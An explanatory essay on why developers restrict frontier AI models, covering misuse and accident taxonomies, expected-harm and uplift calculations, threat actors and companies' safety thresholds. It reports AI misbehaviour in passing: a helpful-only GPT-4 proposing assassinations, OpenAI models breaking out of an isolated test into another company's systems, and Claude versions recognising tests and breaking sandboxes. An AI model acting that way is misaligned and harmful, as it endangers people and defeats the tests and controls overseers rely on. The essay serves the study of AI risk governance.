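# Why AI developers restrict powerful models: deliberate misuse, accidents and catastrophic risk

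## Deliberate misuse, accidents and what counts as a catastrophe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and each can write software, summarise medical papers and answer questions about law or chemistry. The companies that build these models also apply safeguards, which are measures that limit what a model will do, who can use it or for what purpose, such as training it to refuse some requests or filtering its answers. The main reason the companies give is that an unrestricted model could help someone cause a catastrophe on purpose, or could cause one by accident. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, China, the EU, the UK, the US and others also warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from frontier models, "either deliberate or unintentional" (quoted in Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh,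 *Safeguarding the safeguards*, 2023).

There is less agreement on which models count as frontier models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rejects any fixed threshold and defines the frontier by what a model can do, adding that the frontier shifts with the tools and permissions people give the model. A computing threshold lets a company work out in advance whether the law applies to it, but it measures danger only indirectly. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and they ordered a state department to review the definition every year from 2027.

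### Five ways to loosen a model

Calls for "fewer restrictions" can mean quite different changes. A developer has five ways to loosen a model:

- It can weaken refusal training, the stage at which it teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- It can switch off classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous.
- It can widen access, for instance by opening to the public a model that only vetted users could reach before.
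- It can drop contractual limits, the clauses that forbid a customer to use the model for certain purposes.
- It can release the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

Guest and colleagues describe how GPT-4 behaved before it was trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to its users, and only afterwards to be harmless. An outside tester tried the intermediate version, which nobody claims OpenAI meant to release, while posing as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming each one and giving reasons.

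The five changes remove different protections. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, because monitors would catch a malicious user in time, or because the people with access will not abuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces all three arguments from developers' policies. Weaker refusals undermine the first argument, missing classifiers undermine the second, and wider access undermines the third. Dropping a contractual limit changes what the customer is allowed to do with the software, but not the software itself.

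Releasing a model's weights defeats all of these arguments, and it is the one change a developer cannot reverse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that open-weight models cannot be recalled, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is why developers treat security as part of the same problem.

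### Who, if anyone, intends the harm

Much of the research sorts AI risks by intent, because intent largely determines which defences can work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out four areas of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches the best one per cent of skilled adults across most non-physical tasks. In misuse, a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system causes harm that it knows the developer did not want. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting one person or system would not have prevented the harm. For example, AI could make deniable attacks easier and so unsettle the balance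 between rival states.

Shah and colleagues define "knows" very broadly. A model "knows" if the cause of the harm lies in the model or its training, even if it could never put that cause into words. A loan-scoring system biased against minority applicants therefore counts as misaligned. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, that counts as a mistake, because the cause lay in circumstances nobody had described to the system.

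An older, simpler scheme, proposed by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe in 2019, divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure. Guest and colleagues use "accident" to mean that an AI system acts in a way no one intends, which includes both misalignment and mistakes. Bengio and colleagues use similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They split malfunctions into reliability failures, such as fabricated information or faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

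Accidents are harms that neither the user nor the developer intended. They can result from mistakes or from misalignment, which call for different remedies. A system makes mistakes because it lacks ability or information, so a more capable system makes fewer of them. But a misaligned model, which has an unwanted goal, becomes more dangerous as it gets better at planning.

Preventing misalignment can also conflict with preventing misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think better techniques could in principle avoid this trade-off. The helpful-only GPT-4 illustrates the problem, since it did what its user wanted even when that meant proposing murder to someone posing as an anti-AI radical.

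The usual definition of misuse also has a gap. It covers only uses that go against the developer's wishes, so it excludes harm that the developer intends. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", and more obedient models make it worse.

### One blackout, on purpose and by accident

Suppose a regional power grid fails in winter, and people die in hospitals and unheated homes. In one version, a hacker breaks into the grid operator's control systems with help from a model that no longer has the safeguards that would have stopped him. In another, nobody intends harm. The operator has put an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely on its own, in charge of the grid. The agent lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. Shah and colleagues use an attack on infrastructure as an example of misuse and this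 burnt-out line as an example of mistakes.

Harm can also occur when a user without harmful intent relies on a model beyond what it can do safely, which one might call accidental misuse. For example, an engineer might ask an ordinary chatbot for a plan to reroute power and carry it out unchecked. Under DeepMind's definitions this is a mistake, because the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it, even though the user contributed as much to it as the model did. Bengio and colleagues list misleading advice among the known faults of current systems, and they describe "automation bias", people's tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that established safety practice begins by specifying a product's intended use and likely users. That is hard to do for a model that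 will attempt almost any request.

Refusal training and classifiers might stop the hacker, but they would not stop the engineer, because his request is innocent. A vetting scheme would approve him too. A rule against using the model to run critical infrastructure, or a colleague who checks the plan, would protect the grid from him. The effect of loosening restrictions therefore depends on which one is removed. A developer that drops a contractual ban on high-stakes uses may add little to the danger from hackers but a good deal to the danger from tired engineers.

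Weapons make it even harder to separate intent from accident. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, includes both Chernobyl and the accidental release of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in its discussion of accidents. The anthrax came from a military facility, so a state had produced the agent deliberately and then let it escape by accident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets AI laws, covers "attacks or accidents" in its weapons category.

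Shah and colleagues think it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself would lead to severe harm, and they leave mistakes out of their plan. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and that defences that can withstand an attacker should also withstand a mistake. They allow two exceptions: research in which an AI system develops a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and military settings, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The argument about defences is the weaker one. Much of a power grid's protection, for example, is designed to keep outsiders out, so it may not stop a mistake by an AI agent that already controls the grid. Bengio and colleagues also warn that agents leave people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

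### The threat actors

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might use a model to cause harm. The four main kinds in the literature are states, criminal groups, terrorist groups and lone individuals. All four already use AI. Researchers at FAR.AI, which tests safeguards, report in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups to assist in combat and day-to-day operations, and nation states to conduct cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, based partly on AI companies' own security analyses. None of this establishes that these actors needed a model to do these things. Someone who asked a chatbot about a bomb, for example, may have been able to find the same material elsewhere.

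States, criminals, terrorist groups and lone individuals differ in what they lack. States have scientists, laboratories and money, and CAIS counts at least 15 countries that ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. For them, a model mainly adds speed and labour. Criminals mostly want money, and their crimes tend to be numerous and individually small. When Shah and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, most publicly known misuse consisted of manipulated information, such as deepfakes that flattered political candidates and scam calls that impersonated someone. A model could matter most to terrorist groups and lone individuals, because they are more likely to have the motive for mass killing than the means. Shah and colleagues expect capable AI to give one user weapons expertise and a large workforce, and to make that user less dependent on accomplices, who can refuse or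 go to the police.

Many developers' policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI associates that level with terrorism by non-state actors. The higher "Critical" threshold applies to a model that experts could use to develop something new and highly dangerous, or one that could complete the whole process without human intervention.

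### Where a catastrophe begins

Most misuse and most accidents fall far short of catastrophe. Shah and colleagues argue that developers should handle catastrophic risks differently from lesser ones. With lesser harms, developers can release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. With catastrophes, they cannot wait for a first example. Before any test, the scientists of the Manhattan Project had to rule out by theory that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The drawback of such precaution is that developers act on limited evidence and may impose restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

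Shah and colleagues place a fatal self-driving car crash below the threshold for catastrophe, since fatal crashes happen regularly anyway, and human extinction above it. They leave everything in between for society to decide. The World Internet Conference also gives no number, and refers to consequences that are "widespread and difficult to reverse". OpenAI has published three sets of figures, counting its early *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. California's threshold changed during drafting. An Assembly committee summarised an earlier text of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives the final figure.

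| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* | Severe harm to, or death of, "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 ("severe harm") | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 53, earlier draft | Death or serious injury of more than 100 | More than $1 billion |
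| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 ("catastrophic risk") | Death or serious injury of more than 50, in a single incident | More than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* ("systemic risk") | More than 50 fatalities, in a single incident | $1 billion, in a single incident |

The threshold in OpenAI's framework is dozens of times higher than California's in lives and hundreds of times higher in money. An attack that killed 500 people could be a catastrophe under California law and still fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm". OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses figures close to the law's, but it mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries.

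Besides the scale of the harm, California's test requires that the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. On a literal reading, the winter blackout might not qualify in any of its versions, however many people died. The hacker directed the attack himself, the grid agent committed no crime and did not evade anyone's control, and the engineer only took bad advice. The statute also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, and lawful federal government activity.

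All these figures describe how severe an outcome would be. The safety standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow define risk as a combination of a harm's severity and its probability, and the definitions of catastrophe are vague about probability. California requires that a risk be "foreseeable and material", and OpenAI commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability, but neither gives a numerical probability.

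## The reasoning that links fewer restrictions to more risk

Since risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, the case for safeguards can be written as a short calculation. For one kind of misuse, over one year:

expected harm = number of actors with intent and access × chance that each succeeds × size of the harm

The expected harm from misuse is the number of actors who want to cause harm and can reach a model that might help, times each actor's chance of success, times the damage. This is an average over many possible years. If ten groups a year each had a one in a hundred chance of killing fifty people, the expected toll would be five deaths a year, although nobody would die in about nine years out of ten. Similarly, the expected harm from accidents is the number of times people rely on a model where failure could be disastrous, times the chance of failure, times the damage.

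### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 actors a year each attempt an attack that would kill one million people if it succeeded. One attempt in 1,000,000 succeeds without a model's help, and one in 100,000 succeeds with its full help. Safeguards block 95 per cent of the actors from getting that help, and the other 5 per cent find a way round them.

With the safeguards on, 950 actors have the unaided chance of success and 50 have the assisted chance, giving 0.00095 + 0.0005 = 0.00145 expected successes and 1,450 expected deaths a year. With the safeguards off, all 1,000 actors have the assisted chance, giving 0.01 expected successes and 10,000 expected deaths a year. That is one successful attack in about 690 years with the safeguards and one in 100 years without them.

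With safeguards in place, about a third of the remaining risk comes from the 5 per cent of actors who get through them. Loosening them only partly would therefore also increase the risk. If the safeguards stopped 80 per cent of actors instead of 95 per cent, expected successes would nearly double, to 0.0028 a year.

Even with full help, 99,999 attempts out of 100,000 fail, and someone who watched a few hundred attempts would probably see no difference between the two conditions. But help raises the expected deaths per attempt from one to ten. If the same attack killed ten people instead of a million, removing the safeguards would add less than one expected death a decade. Nearly all the argument's strength comes from the size of the harm, so it supports strict limits on a few subjects much better than general caution. It also depends on the number of actors. If there were ten a year instead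 of 1,000, removing the safeguards would add fewer than 90 expected deaths a year, not 8,550.

### What each kind of loosening changes

Weaker refusal training and disabled classifiers both lower the 95 per cent figure in the example and raise the chance of success, because more of the 1,000 actors get the help they ask for. A developer that switches off its classifiers may also lose its warning that someone is planning an attack, and with it the chance to close the account or call the police.

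Wider access raises the number of actors who can use the model. If only vetted laboratories had access, perhaps 20 of the 1,000 actors could use it, and a public release would add the other 980.

Dropping a contractual ban barely changes the expected harm from terrorism, but it raises the expected harm from accidents because customers may rely on the model in more high-stakes settings, where each failure may do more damage.

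Releasing the weights raises both the number of actors, because more people can reach the model, and the chance of success, because the other safeguards no longer hold. The developer cannot take the model back, so the added risk recurs every year. In the example, a developer that switched its safeguards off by mistake and fixed the fault within a month would add about 0.0007 expected successes, while ten years of an unguarded model would add more than a hundred times as much.

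### Marginal risk

The example so far assumes that actors refused by one model have no alternative. Suppose a rival company now offers a weaker model without safeguards, and using that model alone raises an actor's chance of success to 5 in 1,000,000. The 950 refused actors switch to it.

| Expected successes a year | Safeguards on | Safeguards off | Added by removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model | 0.00145 | 0.01 | 0.00855 |
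| Unguarded rival, 5 in 1,000,000 | 0.00525 | 0.01 | 0.00475 |
| Unguarded rival, equally capable | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The weaker unguarded rival removes a little under half of the safeguards' benefit, and an equally capable one removes all of it. Much of the argument about restrictions depends on the empirical question of how many unguarded models exist and how capable they are.

The last column of the table is the marginal risk of removing the safeguards: the risk that one decision adds, compared with the risk that would exist without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the idea to open-weight models, and ask how much these add to the risk from existing technology, such as web search, or from closed models. Their test has six steps:

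1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could build new defences, including defences that use AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

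Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping tools had long made this possible, but open-weight image models let people without any skill produce such images of a particular person, and these images had already harmed people. The models also run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody can stop their spread. The team judged the marginal risk considerable. The second threat was automated searches for software vulnerabilities. The team judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new models as well, and the team knew of no case in which attackers had used open-weight models successfully.

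That second verdict, from February 2024, rested on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. That assumption looks weaker now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. These were not open-weight models, so the incident does not settle how much risk open release adds, but it does show that an assessment of marginal risk can go out of date within two and a half years.

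Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They stress that this does not make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open-weight models add risk. Their own test does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

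The idea has a further weakness when many developers rely on it in turn. Suppose nine unguarded models appear one after another, and each raises a refused actor's chance of success by one in a million, so that it rises from 1 in a million to 10 in a million overall. Each release adds only 0.00095 expected successes a year, and each developer can truthfully call that a small addition to what the previous model allowed. Together the releases add 0.00855, exactly what the first developer would have added by removing all its safeguards. A developer can avoid this problem by also comparing its model with a world that has no such models.

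### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available to them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the performance of people who have the model by that of people who do not, so a ratio of 1 means that the model makes no difference. In the worked example, the uplift is 10 if the refused actors have only ordinary tools and 2 if they have the unguarded rival, so an uplift figure means little unless readers know what the comparison group could use.

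Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that any experiment test at least three conditions: people with web search and other common tools but not the model, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on its answer. Because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, they also want experiments large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold one.

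If nobody in the unaided group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a special warning, because it suggests that the model has made an incapable person capable. But in a small experiment, the ratio can be infinite even if unaided people sometimes succeed. If none of 50 unaided volunteers completes a task, their true success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. No experiment could directly measure a chance of one in a million. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble one step of the process and have to infer from the results how much the model would help with the whole process.

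Risk does not rise in proportion to uplift on one step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak only to double if a future repeat of one laboratory trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does the whole calculation for one threat, in which one to five people, without a state or terrorist organisation behind them, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, divides the possible attackers into biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else. For each group he estimates how many people there are, what share could make a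 virus, how often the authorities would stop them, and how many would try in a given year. He then estimates the chance that a released virus spreads widely, and puts the deaths if it does at about 2.5 million.

Next he imagines an AI system that enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps attackers plan. Before any safeguards, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, because most of the newcomers are graduates or laypeople, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try than laboratory biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. When his central figures are multiplied out, the biologists account for roughly 70 per cent of today's risk, but only about a fifth once the AI system exists.

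Righetti also doubles the rate at which science graduates make an attempt, reasoning that better odds would tempt more of them. The terms of the formula are therefore not independent, and safeguards that lower the chance of success may also reduce the number of people who try.

### Distance to harm, actor by actor

CSIS compares actors by picturing each one climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate marks the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible, and its height represents the difficulty of getting there, not the severity of the harm. The ladder's rungs are money, expertise, materials, equipment, staff and access. Every actor already has some of them, and a model may supply others. CSIS calls a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a barrier on a credible path to harm, so the same skill can be dangerous in one actor's hands but make little difference in another's.

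| Actor | Rungs already in place | What a model can add | How much safeguards hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Usually little money, training or equipment | Instruction, planning, help when something fails | Much of the help, though other barriers often remain |
| Organised non-state groups with funds and some trained members | Premises, money, basic technical skill | The specialist knowledge they lack | Most, because knowledge may be the last missing rung |
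| Criminal groups | Working tools, partners, a way to get paid | More attacks, better aimed | Some, because they can try often and switch tools |
| States | Scientists, laboratories, intelligence services | Speed and labour | Least, because they can build or steal a model |

The formula supports putting capable non-state groups first. Safeguards prevent the most harm when the model's help would make a large difference, the actor intends mass harm, and the actor has no equally good alternative. A group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, can meet all these conditions. Righetti cites estimates that the sect spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The estimated costs of the South African and Iraqi biological weapons programmes were similar, at $30 million and $80 million. A group with that much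 money can rent buildings and buy equipment but may still lack experienced specialists.

Righetti concentrates on lone attackers because they are among the least able today, so AI could make the most difference to them. Whether AI adds more risk through them than through organised groups depends on how capable the model is. A model that supplies only written knowledge is most useful to attackers who already have money, premises and practical skill. If a model could coach a beginner through months of laboratory work, more of the danger would shift to individuals, who are far more numerous.

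Evidence from cybercrime gives only partial support to any ranking of attackers by how much AI helps them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It estimated expected losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with the AI of late 2025. Losses rose in seven of the nine cases, most of all for amateur phishing. They fell for top-level espionage, on the assumption that current tools would hinder such skilled attackers. Between these extremes, the paper found no consistent link between an attacker's skill and the benefit of AI. Most of the estimates came from language models standing in for human experts, with one cybersecurity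 expert checking the results, so they are weak evidence about states.

The exemption for states also has exceptions. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower the barriers of technical knowledge for countries that have nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry but no weapon. Such a country is more like a well-funded terrorist group than a superpower, and a model's refusal might slow it down. But refusals and classifiers don't protect against a state that can steal a model's weights, so only the developer's security can.

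### Where the calculation is weak

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs to these risk estimates. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the annual chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and its low end equals his central estimate without AI. He also asked six specialists and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whose median estimates were similar to his and whose ranges were also wide. Murray and colleagues had nine human experts estimate one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and the humans expected a much larger increase than the language models did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Attackers publish almost nothing about their failures, so even the starting risk without AI is partly guesswork. In biology, experts cited by the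 Federation of American Scientists (2026) say that it is hard to set a baseline for uplift because data are uneven and people learn many laboratory skills by hand and seldom write them down.

Multiplying the three inputs also multiplies their errors. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be a thousand times too high or too low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem, using a standard insurance model. In that model, total loss is the sum of the losses from each event, and the average loss is the expected number of events times the average loss per event. An analyst must know what the events are to use it, but some AI catastrophes have never happened and others have never been imagined, so the analyst has no defined event to assign a probability to. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios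 while insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, where a government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to temper both exaggerated fears and complacency, because implausible steps are easier to spot in a detailed story.

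If loosening a model's restrictions helps only attackers, it raises expected harm whatever the inputs are. But a developer needs to know the size of the increase to weigh it against the downside of refusing legitimate users, and a range that spans a factor of nearly a hundred gives little guidance.

Loosening restrictions may also help defenders. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July break-in within hours instead of days, and the systems in an American government competition found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 patches. Better defences lower every attacker's chance of success, including that of attackers who use other models. In the worked example, defenders would have to cut that chance by more than 85 per cent to offset the removal of the safeguards, or by just under half if the unguarded rival is on the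 market. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, so their estimates may exaggerate the net harm. A developer can also help defenders without loosening restrictions for everyone by giving only vetted defenders a less restricted model, an arrangement called trusted access.

A model that supplies information cannot remove every obstacle. Suppose that an attack needs knowledge, materials and an undetected release, and that an unaided attacker has a one in a hundred chance at each. The overall chance is one in a million. A model that raises the chance of getting the knowledge right to one in ten raises the overall chance to one in 100,000. Even a perfect tutor could raise it only to one in 10,000, because the other two obstacles would remain. CSIS notes that a model may explain how to enrich uranium without supplying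 centrifuges, and may write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success in the laboratory from 1 to 10 per cent, with nothing else changed, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. But when an AI system lowers two barriers at once, the effects multiply. Cyberattacks also present few physical obstacles, because nearly every step takes place on a computer. CSIS judges that OpenAI's models completed much of this process by themselves.

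Governments can also strengthen obstacles outside the model, such as the screening of people who order DNA. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent, and it rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers. Because the 0.4 per cent estimate assumes both measures, it doesn't show how much the limits on models would reduce the risk without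 the screening.

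## How developers turn threats into safeguards

Screening DNA orders takes a law, but developers set most of the limits on their own models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of misuse depends largely on which safeguards developers choose and how well they test them. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first written policy for making these choices. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and came up with the idea of such policies.

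The policies differ in detail, but most describe the same procedure. The company names a threat and works out what ability would let a model make that threat worse. That ability becomes a capability threshold. The company then tests its models, applies stronger safeguards to any model that reaches the threshold, and judges whether they are good enough.

### From a threat to a threshold

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. For each, it sets a threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm that way. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which METR quoted in December 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment.

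OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version METR quoted at the same time, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It rates a model "High" if the model significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI needs safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development, even if it never plans to release it. A model that stays inside the company can still do harm if someone steals it or if it acts against its developers' wishes.

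Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **New weapons:** the model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.
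- **Sabotage:** people rely on the AI system so heavily, and it has so much access and skill at concealment, that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** the model can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet a month before it took effect, Anthropic launched a model with the company's strictest safeguards so far, which were aimed largely at preventing cyberattacks. Anthropic describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

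All three companies define their weapons thresholds by the kind of person the model would help.

| Threshold | Who the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background, making a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert making a new and highly dangerous threat, or nobody, if the model can do the whole job itself | No comparison given |
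| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as a science degree | No comparison given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

These thresholds mainly concern lone individuals, terrorist groups and well-funded teams. Anthropic's upper threshold used to cover substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", but the current version describes a private team of a kind the company considers realistic. States come up mostly in connection with theft of the model weights, which fits the earlier conclusion that refusals hold states back least.

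OpenAI and Anthropic measure marginal risk against a fixed baseline from 2021 or 2023. That baseline stays the same when a rival releases a stronger model, so small increases in risk don't add up unnoticed.

But the companies also left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. DeepMind says its use of its own measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, which the company gave up in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

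### Testing a model and reading the result

Testers try to find the most a model can do, because an attacker with months to spare won't give up after one bad answer. OpenAI has tested versions of its models without their safeguards. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of an earlier Claude included trials of how much it helped novices and a public set of biology questions. But tests can miss what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much of what its models could do.

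Models may also recognise when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two versions of Claude released in November 2026 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. It matters most for tests of misalignment, which are meant to show what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

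No particular score puts a model over a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, reasoning that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It began requiring a positive argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He agrees with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached the new-weapons threshold, but asks how much higher a score would have changed that judgment. Without such a number, outsiders have little to check the decision against, and a series of modest improvements may never include an obvious moment to act.

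Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model has crossed a line. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the effective gain is ninefold, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling the speed of progress is a much stronger condition than doubling researchers' productivity.

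In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

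On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest model alone probably had not. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the policy lets the company act on expected progress. If it waited for proof, the safeguards would come after the research they were supposed to govern. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

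### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

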